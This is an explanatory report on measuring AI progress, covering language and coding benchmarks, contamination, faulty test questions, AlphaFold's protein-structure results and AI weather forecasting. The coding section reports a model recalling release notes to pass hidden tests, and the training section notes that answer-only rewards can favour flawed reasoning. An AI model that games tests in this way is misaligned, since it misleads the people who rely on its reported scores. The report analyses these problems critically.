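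Testing a model on a game once also doesn't show whether it improves with experience. For *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), Epoch AI had models repeatedly play Earthborne Rangers, a complex board game. People normally improve at a game like that, but in July 2026, two months before GPT-6 Astra, Epoch AI found little evidence that the models did.

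## Language tests, from GLUE to Humanity's Last Exam

The general models that now win at Slay the Spire and NetHack began as programs that predict text. Researchers have tested their knowledge and reasoning with a series of exams, writing a harder one each time the best models neared the top score on the previous one. The tasks included telling whether a film review was favourable in 2018, and translating an inscription on a Roman tombstone by 2025.

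### Next-word prediction and attention

A language model handles text as tokens, which are common words or parts of words. OpenAI's GPT-2 has a list of 50,257 of them. For any passage, the network gives every token on the list a probability of coming next, and training compares those probabilities with the token that actually came next:

loss = −ln(probability of the actual next token)

If a network gives "Lima" a probability of 0.25 after "The capital of Peru is", its loss is 1.39, and if training raises the probability to 0.5, the loss falls to 0.69. The correct answer is always the next token in the text, so developers can train on a large part of the public internet without paying anyone to label it. The network learns grammar, facts and some reasoning because they improve its predictions. To generate text, the program chooses a likely token, adds it to the passage and runs the network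 again.

Nearly all leading language models are transformers, a design that Ashish Vaswani and colleagues, mostly at Google, published in 2017. Each token enters the network as a list of numbers. An attention step in every layer then lets it take in information from the tokens before it. From each token's numbers, the network calculates three further lists: a query, a key and a value. To work out how much "is" should draw on "Peru", it multiplies the query of "is" by the key of "Peru", entry by entry, adds up the results and divides by the square root of the list's length. It then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

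weight = e^score / sum of e^score over all the tokens

Suppose the query of "is" is (2, 0, 0, 2). To keep the sum short, the table covers only three of the tokens and one entry of each value.

| Token | Key | Score | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peru | (1, 0, 1, 1) | (2 + 2) / 2 = 2 | 0.67 | 1.0 |
| capital | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 / 2 = 1 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| is | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 / 2 = 0 | 0.09 | 0 |

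The output for "is" is the weighted average of the values, 0.67 × 1.0 + 0.24 × 0.5 + 0.09 × 0 = 0.79, so it contains mostly information from "Peru" and some from "capital". Later layers can use this mixture to raise the probability of "Lima". The largest GPT-3 model does 96 such calculations in parallel in each of its 96 layers, each with its own learned parameters. Earlier text networks processed a passage one word at a time, whereas a transformer can process every position in a training passage at once, which makes much better use of graphics chips.

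### Requests for a short text, from GPT-2 to GPT-6

OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) had 1.5 billion parameters. Given two sentences about scientists finding English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, it continued the news story for several fluent paragraphs, which OpenAI picked as the best of ten attempts. The continuation contradicted itself by naming the animals after their "distinctive horn" and then describing them as four-horned.

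GPT-3 (2020) had 175 billion parameters and much the same design as GPT-2. OpenAI had it write articles of about 200 words from headlines, then asked people whether a machine had written them. People were right 52% of the time, barely better than guessing. The articles read well but contained made-up details.

GPT-4 (2023) could also follow awkward instructions. In OpenAI's demonstration, it explained the plot of Cinderella in one sentence whose 26 words began with the letters A to Z in order, ending with "xenial youth, zealously".

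Current models can write a text and do the research behind it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes the model searching online, analysing scientific data, plotting the results and drafting a summary in the user's own document editor. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, including short research reports, with about the same background a new employee would get. Mantell and Stewart report that the best models did well on coding and data analysis but fell short at designing informative experiments and interpreting results. Misjudging what results mean is now the typical failing, whereas seven years ago it was miscounting a unicorn's horns. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested newer models in November, and none met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

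### Five exams

| Test | Published | Sample task | Early score | Human score | Latest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE | April 2018 | Decide whether two questions mean the same thing | 70.0 | 87.1, crowdworkers | 91.3, in 2022 |
| SuperGLUE | May 2019 | Pick the likelier cause of an event | 71.5 | 89.8, mostly crowdworkers | 91.3, in 2022 |
| MMLU | September 2020 | Answer a multiple-choice question on law or physics | 43.9% | 89.8%, estimate for experts | Above 90% since 2024 |
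| GPQA | November 2023 | Work out the product of a series of chemical reactions | 39% | 65%, specialists in the subject | 93%, in December 2025, on the Diamond subset |
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | Say how many paired tendons a certain hummingbird bone supports | 8% | About 90%, experts in their own fields | 74.3%, in November 2026 |

SuperGLUE kept GLUE's format and replaced most of the tasks with harder ones. In one task, the system reads that a man broke his toe and must choose whether the cause was a hole in his sock or a hammer dropped on his foot. Microsoft's DeBERTa passed the human score in January 2021, about 20 months after the test appeared.

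MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) tests knowledge, whereas earlier tests focused on understanding sentences. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues collected about 16,000 four-choice questions in 57 subjects, many from real exams. Random guessing scores about 25%, and most models in 2020 scored only slightly higher. GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023.

David Rein and colleagues designed GPQA so that people couldn't easily find the answers by searching the web. They asked people who had or were pursuing PhDs to write questions in biology, physics and chemistry, then gave the questions to equally qualified people from other fields, who got only 34% right despite having web access and spending more than half an hour on each question. Researchers now mostly use GPQA Diamond, the 198 hardest and most reliable questions, on which experts recruited by OpenAI scored about 70%.

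Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 contributors, and 41% of them are on mathematics. Riemer and Peter (2026), in *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'*, explain that the organisers tried every question on leading models and rejected those the models got right. GPT-4o then scored 2.7% and OpenAI's o1 scored 8%. This filter guarantees a low starting score. A new model of equal ability but different weak spots would score higher than the models used as filters, so some of the early rise may not reflect progress.

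That can't explain much of the later rise in scores. OpenAI's deep research, an agent that searches the web, reached 26% within weeks, according to Fortune (2025). The organisers had thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025, but Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* reports a best score of 48.4% in mid-February 2026. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 74.3%, according to Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam*.

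Models took 14 months to reach the human score on GLUE, 20 on SuperGLUE, more than three years on MMLU and about ten months on GPQA Diamond. The time did not shrink steadily, partly because the human scores represent very different people. MMLU's 89.8% is an estimate based partly on the results of top exam-takers, whereas GPQA's score comes from individual specialists who sat the test. The 90% for Humanity's Last Exam describes many experts, each answering questions in one field. No single person could come near 90% on the whole exam, so a model that scores 74% answers far more of it correctly than anyone alive could.

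### What raised the scores after pre-training

Pre-training is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next word. Larger models and more text improved the results, but four later developments changed how well a model could use what it had learned.

OpenAI showed with GPT-3 that a model could learn a task from examples in its prompt. If a user writes three English words with their French translations, then a fourth English word, the most likely continuation is that word's translation. The model's parameters don't change, because the attention step uses the examples as it would any earlier text. GPT-3 scored 71.8 on SuperGLUE with 32 examples per task, while a large version of BERT scored 69.0 after training on thousands of examples for most tasks.

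In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google put worked solutions instead of bare answers in the prompt's examples, and the model began to write out its own working. Its score on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 18% to 57%. A transformer does a fixed amount of calculation for each token, so a hard problem may need more steps than one pass through the layers allows. If the model writes "23 × 4 = 92", it can use the 92 as input for later steps.

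Training on human feedback made models follow requests. A pre-trained model may respond to a question with more questions, since lists of questions are common online. For InstructGPT (2022), OpenAI collected good answers for the model to imitate, then had people rank several of its answers to the same prompt. A second network learned to give each answer a score, r, that matched their choices:

chance that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(B's score − A's score))

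If two answers score 2 and 1, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is 73%. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the language model to produce answers with higher scores. People preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. But the training added little to exam results. On the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams, GPT-4 averaged 73.7% before it and 74.0% after. The training therefore explains very little of the rise in MMLU scores, though it explains much of ChatGPT's popularity.

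Exam scores did jump when developers applied reinforcement learning to problems with answers that a program can check. The model writes several solutions to the same problem, and the program compares each final answer with the correct one or runs the code it produced. Training then makes the successful solutions more likely. In the version used for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, each solution's reward is measured against the rest of its group, which, as Stanford HAI notes, removes the need for a separate network to judge the answers:

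advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If right answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, and 2 of 8 solutions are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right solution then gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training raises the probability of every token in the right solutions and lowers it in the wrong ones. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, the model learns nothing from the group, so the problems must be neither too easy nor too hard for the model.

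Without being shown how to reason, the model starts to work at greater length, double-check itself and abandon bad approaches more often, because doing so leads to more right answers. However, a program that checks only the final answer also rewards bad reasoning that happens to produce the right one. Models trained this way are called reasoning models. The first prominent one, OpenAI's o1, scored 77.3% on GPQA Diamond in September 2024, compared with 50.6% for GPT-4o. Extra working time still helps. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 66.2% on Humanity's Last Exam at its "high" effort setting and 74.3% at the maximum.

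More of this training could still improve models in September 2026. The coding company Cognition further trained Kimi K3, a Chinese model that had already received a great deal of it. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) reports that the extra round added 5 to 6 points on many benchmarks.

### Tests of programming

Programming suits this kind of training because a computer can run the result. It has also gone through tests quickly.

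| Test | Published | Task | Early score | Latest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | July 2021 | Write a short Python function from a description | 28.8% | Above 90% since 2024 |
| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | Fix a reported problem in real software | 33.2% | 80.9%, in February 2026 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 2025 | Make longer changes of the same kind | 23.3% | 80.3%, eight months later |
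| FrontierCode 2.0 | October 2026 | Make a change that the software's maintainers would accept | 45.5% | 49.1%, in November 2026 |

HumanEval's 164 problems are small puzzles, such as checking whether any two numbers in a list differ by less than a given amount. GPT-3 solved none. OpenAI's Codex, a similar model with further training on public code, solved 28.8%.

SWE-bench Verified uses 500 problems that users reported in 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and must edit the code to solve the problem. Hidden tests then check that the problem is gone and nothing else has broken.

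OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified by having experts remove bad tasks, but it stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious faults in 82 tasks, or 59.4%. In one, the hidden tests call a function named get_annotation, which the problem description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. The faulty tasks make up 16% of the benchmark, so a model that solved all the others would score about 84%. The best score had already reached 80.9%.

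The audit also found contamination. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce details of some original fixes from memory, and Gemini needed only a task's identification number to do so. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and while working on one of them it recalled release notes that named the setting the hidden tests required. Those 31 tasks account for 6 points of its score. Memory may have helped on ordinary tasks too, so it is unclear exactly how much of the rise from 33% to 81% came from better programming.

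OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, then withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Some have tests that reject correct work, while others have tests so weak that an incomplete fix passes. Since only about 70% of the tasks are sound, a score of 80.3% must include at least about 10 points from broken ones.

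FrontierCode avoids some of these faults by having people write tasks specifically for the benchmark. More than 20 maintainers of open-source projects spent over 40 hours on each task, according to Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026). Hidden tests check whether the code works, and a list of criteria covers whether it fits the project. A solution that fails any essential criterion gets 0, and the rest get a weighted score, so a score of 45.5% doesn't mean the model solved 45.5% of the tasks.

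Many criteria cover things that the request leaves out. For example, if a user reports a bug in one part of the program and a similar part has the same bug, a good solution fixes both. Older tests tend to spell out every requirement, which hides models' weakness at inferring unstated ones. Claude Opus 5.5 led at launch with 45.5%, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 49.1% for the newer Fable 5.2. Cognition sells a coding agent and trains its own models, so outside checks would be useful. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a review of the previous version, gives the verdict "Not enough info".

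### Old exams with new questions

Recht and colleagues tested ImageNet's scores by collecting new photographs. Language researchers have done the same with questions.

In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI wrote about 1,200 new problems to match GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. People found the two sets equally hard. Several families of models scored lower on the new set, by up to 8 points, and models that could more easily reproduce GSM8K's text tended to drop further. The leading models of the time hardly dropped. Some developers' GSM8K scores were therefore inflated, but memorised answers don't explain the best models' progress on the test.

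In 2024, researchers at Microsoft built a replacement for MMLU called MMLU-CF. GPT-4o scored 73.4% on it, compared with 88.0% on the original. The researchers had reworded questions, shuffled the answers and sometimes replaced an option with "None of the other choices". Those changes make memorised answers useless, but they can also make a question harder for someone who has never seen it. As with the new ImageNet photographs, the drop combines contamination with difficulty. Contamination could therefore plausibly explain at most 15 points of the rise in MMLU scores, which was more than 40 points.

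A subtler problem is that models can train on the type of question a test uses without seeing the test's own questions. Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, Florian Dorner and Moritz Hardt found that, for the same training compute, open models released after November 2023 did better on MMLU and GSM8K than earlier ones. When the researchers gave every model the same extra training on similar questions, the newer models' advantage disappeared. It had probably come from more practice with exam questions, which developers had begun to include in training. The study covered models of up to about 70 billion parameters and compared them at equal compute, so it doesn't rule out that larger models were better.

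### Faulty questions and the 42% figure

Stanford HAI's range of 2% to 42% for invalid questions comes from a misprint. Stanford HAI credits the 42% figure, which is for GSM8K, to *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025). Truong and colleagues chose 50 questions per test for experts to review by looking for odd patterns of answers, such as questions that strong models got wrong and weak ones got right.

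Stanford HAI's other figures include 9%, 23% and 31%, which must be numbers of questions rather than percentages, because none of them gives a whole number out of 50 questions (9% would be 4.5). For GSM8K, 42 out of 50 is 84%, the top rate that Truong and colleagues report for the questions they flagged. An earlier review had marked 88 of 997 GSM8K questions as invalid, and Truong and colleagues found 16 more, bringing the total to about 10% of the set.

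Many of the faults were in the scoring. The answer to one GSM8K problem is the price of some popsicles and ice cream bars, and the scoring program accepted "$7" but marked "$7.00" wrong. Such faults usually make models look less capable than they are, and they matter most when scores are near the maximum. DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest to second-highest on GSM8K after the questions were revised.

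Harder exams don't necessarily contain fewer errors. A 2024 review of MMLU estimated that 6.5% of its questions contain errors, which may be why scores levelled off a little above 90%. For Humanity's Last Exam, the research organisation FutureHouse judged in 2025 that published evidence contradicted 29% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions, while the organisers' own check found about 18%. Few people can check a question at the edge of a specialist field. The exam's filter, which kept questions that models failed, also let errors through, because a model that correctly answered a question with a wrong official answer was counted as failing.

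### Hardt's case for rankings

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" (Quanta Magazine, *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art*, 2026). In his textbook, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025), he accepts most of the complaints against them. Competition for high scores encourages developers to exploit quirks of a test, which makes the results misleading, especially when models are compared with people.

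Yet Hardt argues that benchmarks are good for ranking models. A summary of the argument from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems describes an experiment with ImageNot, a dataset as large as ImageNet but made from messy web data and designed to be as different from ImageNet as possible. Researchers trained the main network designs of the ImageNet era from scratch on ImageNot. The designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet, even though accuracy on one dataset doesn't carry over to another.

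FrontierCode offers a small check on whether this holds for current language models. Cognition tested eight on both versions 1.1 and 2.0.

| Model | Version 1.1 | Place | Version 2.0 | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 1st | 45.5% | 1st |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 2nd | 42.8% | 2nd |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 3rd | 23.9% | 6th |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 4th | 28.6% | 3rd |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 5th | 26.3% | 4th |
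| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 6th | 24.3% | 5th |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 7th | 17.7% | 8th |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 8th | 19.3% | 7th |

The order changed little even though the scores changed a great deal, except that SWE-2, Cognition's own model, fell from third place to sixth. Cognition had used version 1.1 when it presented the model, so SWE-2 may have fitted that version's tasks unusually well. It still beats Kimi K3, the model it started from, by 6 points on both versions, so the gain from the extra reinforcement learning carried over to new tasks.

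Rankings are less reliable when models have similar scores, as DeepSeek-R1's jump on GSM8K shows, or when only some of them were trained for the test. Neither problem casts doubt on the order of GPT-2, GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra, but we can't tell from the order how much better each model was than the one before. A rise from 8% to 74% on Humanity's Last Exam is larger in points than one from 44% to 90% on MMLU, but it isn't necessarily a bigger advance.

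Riemer and Peter go further, arguing that a rising score shows only that models have become better at the kind of question in the exam. Their claim is too strong for the whole record, since the same models also improved at unfamiliar games and at repairing software, which training for an academic exam would hardly teach. But it is a fair warning about any single test. The two models at the top of Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks were among those that fell short of its standard for an employee.

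## Predicting protein structures and the weather

Deep learning has overtaken older methods at predicting the shapes of proteins and forecasting the weather up to two weeks ahead, two problems that had occupied researchers for decades. Scientists can check these predictions against measurements, whereas people write the answers to exam questions and sometimes get them wrong.

### The folding problem and the CASP contest

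Proteins perform many of the functions of living cells, such as digesting food and carrying oxygen. Each protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, or residues once they are part of the chain. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Laboratories can read a protein's sequence of amino acids cheaply, but measuring its shape with X-rays or an electron microscope can take years. In 2020, databases held about 180 million sequences but only about 170,000 measured structures, according to DeepMind's *AlphaFold* (2020).

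Most researchers in this field use "the protein folding problem" to mean predicting a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence alone. A program can't try every possible shape. In 1969, Cyrus Levinthal estimated that a typical protein could take 10³⁰⁰ of them.

CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) has tested prediction methods every two years since 1994. *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021) describes the procedure. The organisers collect proteins whose structures a laboratory is about to measure, or has just measured but not published. They send the sequences to teams, which usually have three weeks to return predicted structures. Independent assessors then compare these with the measured structures. Developers can't train on unpublished structures, so CASP largely avoids the contamination that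 affects language tests.

CASP's main score is the global distance test, or GDT. A program lays the predicted chain over the measured one and checks how far each residue is from its correct position. Distances are in ångströms (Å), and a carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide. *Recent Progress of Protein Tertiary Structure Prediction* gives the formula:

GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

P₁ is the percentage of residues within 1 Å of the right place, P₂ the percentage within 2 Å, and so on. If 40% of residues are within 1 Å, 70% within 2 Å, 90% within 4 Å and all of them within 8 Å, the GDT is 75. A GDT above 50 usually means the chain's overall fold is right. A prediction that scores around 90 is about as accurate as a laboratory measurement.

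### The jumps of 2018 and 2020

The hardest proteins in CASP have no detectable similarity to any protein of known structure. The table's median scores for the best team on these proteins come from DeepMind and AIhub's *alphafold advances protein folding research* (2020). The next column uses any team's best prediction for each protein, so its early scores are higher.

| Year | Leading system | Hardest proteins, best team | Hardest proteins, best of all teams | All proteins, best of all teams |
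|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | | about 40 | 52.9 | |
| 2018 | AlphaFold | under 60 | 65.7 | |
| 2020 | AlphaFold 2 | 87.0 | about 85 | median above 90 |
| 2022 | Systems built on AlphaFold 2 | | | slightly higher |
| 2024 | Systems built on AlphaFold 2 and 3 | | | almost no further gain |

(The 85 for 2020 is the hard end of a trend line, which a few very low scores pull down.)

Progress had sped up before DeepMind entered the contest. For proteins with relatives whose structures are known, CASP reports that accuracy improved more between 2014 and 2016 than in the previous ten years. For harder proteins, much of the improvement came from comparing the sequences of related proteins. If two residues touch, a mutation in one often goes with a compensating mutation in the other, so positions that change together are probably close together in the folded chain. The best method for predicting which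 residues touch was right 27% of the time in 2014, 47% in 2016 and 70% in 2018.

The first AlphaFold, which led the field in 2018, used this clue with a convolutional network. The network treated the table of correlated mutations much like a picture and turned it into a table of distances between residues. A separate procedure then searched for a shape that fitted those distances.

By 2020, other teams had overtaken the first AlphaFold, but that year's jump in accuracy came almost entirely from AlphaFold 2. Other teams made better predictions than AlphaFold 2 for only four of the 96 targets. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that AlphaFold 2's median error along the chain was 0.96 Å, compared with 2.8 Å for the next best method. On 3,144 chains that laboratories published after the system's training data ended, the median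 error was 1.46 Å, so the result didn't depend on CASP's choice of proteins.

About two-thirds of the CASP targets scored above 90. Some of the remaining differences between predictions and measurements were probably errors or side effects of the measurements. To use X-rays, for instance, a laboratory has to pack a protein into a crystal, where neighbouring molecules can bend it. An assessor examined 105 residues where good predictions disagreed with the measurements and found that 64 were close to a neighbouring molecule. In another case, the best predictions fitted the raw laboratory data better than the laboratory's own structure did.

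### How AlphaFold 2 turns a sequence into a shape

AlphaFold 2 first uses ordinary software to search databases of billions of sequences for relatives of the protein, mostly from other species. The software lines these up in a table with one row per sequence and one column per residue. It also looks for measured structures of similar proteins to use as rough templates.

The network then builds a second table, with an entry for every pair of residues. For a protein of 300 residues, this table has 90,000 entries, each a list of numbers about how the two residues relate. A stack of 48 blocks refines both tables together. In each block, the network uses patterns in the sequence table to update the pair table. It also uses the pair table to guide how it applies attention, the central operation in language models, to the sequences.

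The pair table should describe a shape that could exist. If residue A is 5 Å from B, and B is 6 Å from C, then A and C can't be more than 11 Å apart. The network therefore updates the entry for A and C using the entries for A–B and B–C, and it does this for every group of three residues. These updates make the distance rule easier to learn but don't enforce it.

Next, a structure module produces coordinates. It treats each residue as a small rigid piece that can move and turn freely. All the pieces start at the same point, and the module shifts and rotates them over several rounds until they form a folded chain. It also sets the angles of the side chains, the groups of atoms that stick out from the main chain.

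The results go back into the network, which runs four times in all. When the researchers extracted a structure after every block, one easy protein had taken its final shape within the first few blocks. The network kept rearranging the pieces of ORF8, a protein from the virus that causes Covid-19, almost to the end.

Each residue also gets a confidence score from 0 to 100, which predicts how well its position relative to nearby residues will match the measurement. Averaged over a whole protein, it's a good guide. On 10,795 chains, the fitted line was

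actual accuracy = 0.997 × confidence − 1.17

so a protein with an average confidence of 90 would have an expected accuracy of about 88.6. Individual proteins can still fall well above or below the line.

### The biology in the design

DeepMind built much of what scientists already knew about protein biology and geometry into AlphaFold 2, through the related sequences, the triangles and the rigid pieces. A special form of attention gives the same result however the whole protein is rotated. Training compares the predicted atom positions with the measured ones relative to each residue's position and orientation, which also teaches the network to tell a shape from its mirror image.

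But Jumper and colleagues left the network to learn much of the detail. They gave it no formula for hydrogen bonds, which help hold a protein together, and no fixed statistic for spotting correlated mutations. The structure module can break the chain while it works. A physical simulation at the end fixes the joints in the chain, but doesn't make the prediction more accurate. CASP's organisers had expected since 2008 that this kind of simulation would be essential for getting individual atoms right, but in 2021 they concluded that they had probably been wrong.

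The system also learned from its own predictions. A first version predicted structures for about 350,000 sequences, and the researchers kept its confident predictions. They then trained a new network from scratch, taking three-quarters of its examples from these predictions and the rest from real measurements. The main training run took about 11 days on 128 cores of Google's TPU chips, which DeepMind called modest by the standards of 2020. AlphaFold 2 therefore doesn't fit well with the view that AI's gains come mainly from scaling up simple methods.

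### AlphaFold 3 and the contests of 2024 and 2026

AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs published in 2024, replaced AlphaFold 2's structure module with a diffusion model. The model starts from random atom positions, much as diffusion-based image generators start from random pixels. AlphaFold 3 can model proteins together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs.

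For single proteins, it made little difference to the top scores. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025), in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, report that the best predictions in 2024 were almost exactly as accurate as those in 2022, probably because most had reached the limit set by errors in the measurements. CASP's original test is close to saturated, although there were fewer bad predictions in 2024 than before.

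Structures are harder to predict for groups of proteins that bind to each other. Accuracy almost doubled in 2022, when teams adapted AlphaFold 2 to these groups, but *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* found that even the leading teams in 2024 predicted only slightly more than half of the groups tested to high accuracy. Antibodies are especially difficult because an antibody and its target don't evolve together over millions of years, so they lack the correlated mutations that reveal contacts within a protein.

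On drug-like molecules, AlphaFold 3 beat every team that entered. Its median error was just over 1 Å. A chemist choosing the next compound to make would need roughly that accuracy, so about half of its predictions were good enough. The cases were fairly easy because laboratories had already measured the same proteins with similar molecules attached.

Predictions of how strongly a molecule binds were much worse. The best ranking had a correlation of 0.42 with the true order, so it put about 71% of pairs of molecules in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. The results didn't improve when the organisers then gave the teams the measured structures, so knowing the correct shape was evidently not enough to tell which molecules bind strongly.

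The latest contest ended with a meeting in Rome in November 2026. According to *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (Mao and Yang, 2026), a report by China's state news agency, a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin took several first places, including for single proteins and for antibodies bound to their targets. The team's system runs several prediction programs side by side and picks the best result. The report gives no GDT scores, so we can't tell from it how much accuracy improved.

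*Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) tested whether general AI agents that write code could predict protein structures themselves. The agents did reasonably well with access to databases of sequences and structures, but much worse without it. They were barely better than chance at choosing the best of their own attempts.

### What biologists use the predictions for

Predicted structures help laboratories interpret their measurements. Researchers often need a good first guess at a protein's structure to work out the actual structure from the X-rays its crystal scatters. During the 2020 contest, AlphaFold 2's predictions helped solve four structures. Andrei Lupas, one of the assessors, had been stuck on a protein for almost ten years before a prediction let him solve its structure.

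The predictions also cover proteins whose structures no one has measured. By 2021, experiments had revealed the positions of only 17% of the residues in human proteins. That year, Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*, applied AlphaFold 2 to nearly all human proteins. In 2022, DeepMind released predictions for almost every protein known to science. A newer open-source system, ESMFold2, produced a still larger atlas in May 2026, according to Callaway and Naddaf (2026), in *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts*. Biologists can look up a protein's likely shape before deciding what to test, and drug developers use the shapes to look for places where a molecule might bind. For this work, John Jumper and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with David Baker, who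 designs new proteins.

### Moving proteins, rare sequences and mutations

Many proteins switch between shapes as they work, and some have stretches with no fixed shape. AlphaFold 2 learned to produce the shape most likely to appear in the public database of measured structures, which is usually only one of the shapes a protein takes. The 2024 contest had ten targets that each had several distinct shapes. The assessors counted five as partial successes. Only one prediction of a previously unknown shape was highly accurate, and the database already contained distant relatives of that protein in a similar state.

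AlphaFold 2 is also much less accurate when its search finds fewer than about 30 related sequences. Finding more than 100 brings only small gains. Jumper and colleagues suspect that the network needs these sequences to find roughly the right fold, but can refine it without them.

Mutations are a weakness for a similar reason. Many inherited diseases come from a change to a single amino acid. The altered sequence has almost the same relatives as the healthy one, so the predicted shape often barely changes, even if the real protein would unfold. There are exceptions, such as in 2022, when several teams correctly predicted that one mutation would make two copies of a protein swap parts. But a confident prediction for a mutated protein isn't evidence that the mutation is harmless.

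### Learning the weather from reanalysis

Weather forecasting was already far more successful than protein prediction when deep learning arrived. A physical weather model divides the atmosphere into a grid and uses equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture to calculate how each part will change. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which serves most of Europe's national weather services, runs the models that researchers usually try to beat.

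AI weather models learn from ERA5, a reanalysis by ECMWF that reconstructs the state of the atmosphere hour by hour over several decades. It combines old observations with a physical model, which fills in the gaps where no one was measuring, to produce a complete record on a regular grid.

DeepMind's GraphCast takes two states of the atmosphere, six hours apart, and predicts the state six hours later. The prediction becomes part of the input for the next step, and 40 steps make a ten-day forecast. The grid has a point every quarter of a degree, or about a million points. The network passes information between them along a mesh of short and long links, so nearby and distant weather can affect the result. Training reduces the squared difference between the predictions and the reanalysis.

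*GraphCast* (2022) reports that its model makes a ten-day forecast in less than a minute and that it beat the best physics-based system for single forecasts on 90% of 1,380 measures. One such measure might be for temperature at a certain height, a certain number of days ahead.

Training on squared error can favor forecasts of weather that won't happen. If a storm is equally likely to bring a town 40 mm of rain or miss it, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 20 mm. Forecasters deal with this uncertainty by running an ensemble, a set of slightly different forecasts, and counting how many show the storm hitting the town.

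GenCast, which Ilan Price and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2024, produces such a set with a diffusion model. Each forecast starts from different random noise, so each gives one plausible version of the weather instead of an average. The usual score for ensembles, on which lower is better, is

score = average distance from the forecasts to the outcome − ½ × average distance between the forecasts

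Suppose two forecasts give 30 and 34 degrees and the temperature turns out to be 35. Their average distance from the outcome is 3. The average distance between them, counting each one's distance from itself, is (0 + 4 + 4 + 0) / 4 = 2. Half of that is subtracted, so the score is 3 − 1 = 2. A single forecast of 32, their average, would score 3, which is worse. A spread that reflects the real uncertainty improves the score, but only if the forecasts are also close to what happens.

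| Year | System | Forecasts at a time | Result against ECMWF's physical models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GraphCast | 1 | Better on 90% of 1,380 measures |
| 2024 | GenCast | 50 | Better on 97% of 1,320 measures |
| 2025 | ECMWF's AIFS ENS | 51 | Up to 20% better, on many measures |

### What forecasting centres run

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) put its AI model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), into daily use in February 2025. An ensemble version followed on 1 July, and ECMWF (2025) reports gains of up to 20% over physical models for variables that include surface temperature. It has 229 million parameters and was trained on 38 years of reanalysis and eight years of more recent data. Its grid points are about 30 km apart, so it shows less local detail than the physical model.

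On 12 May 2026, ECMWF upgraded both systems together. The new AIFS also predicts ocean waves and more conditions on land and in the stratosphere, according to *Implementation of AIFS v2* by Clare, Hahner and colleagues. At the same time, ECMWF stopped its experimental runs of GraphCast and other outside models. The US weather agency, NOAA, began running its own AI models in December 2025, which it had developed from GraphCast.

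The physical models are still in use, and the AI models depend on them. Every forecast starts from an estimate of the current weather, which ECMWF's physical system produces from the latest observations. ECMWF (2026) therefore expects most upgrades to the physical system to require upgrading the AI system too.

### Record-breaking weather

A model that learns from past weather might fail when conditions are more extreme than anything in its training data. Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues tested this in 2025 on record-breaking heat, cold and wind. They found that ECMWF's physical model beat GraphCast and other AI models, which tended to predict too few records and underestimate how extreme they were.

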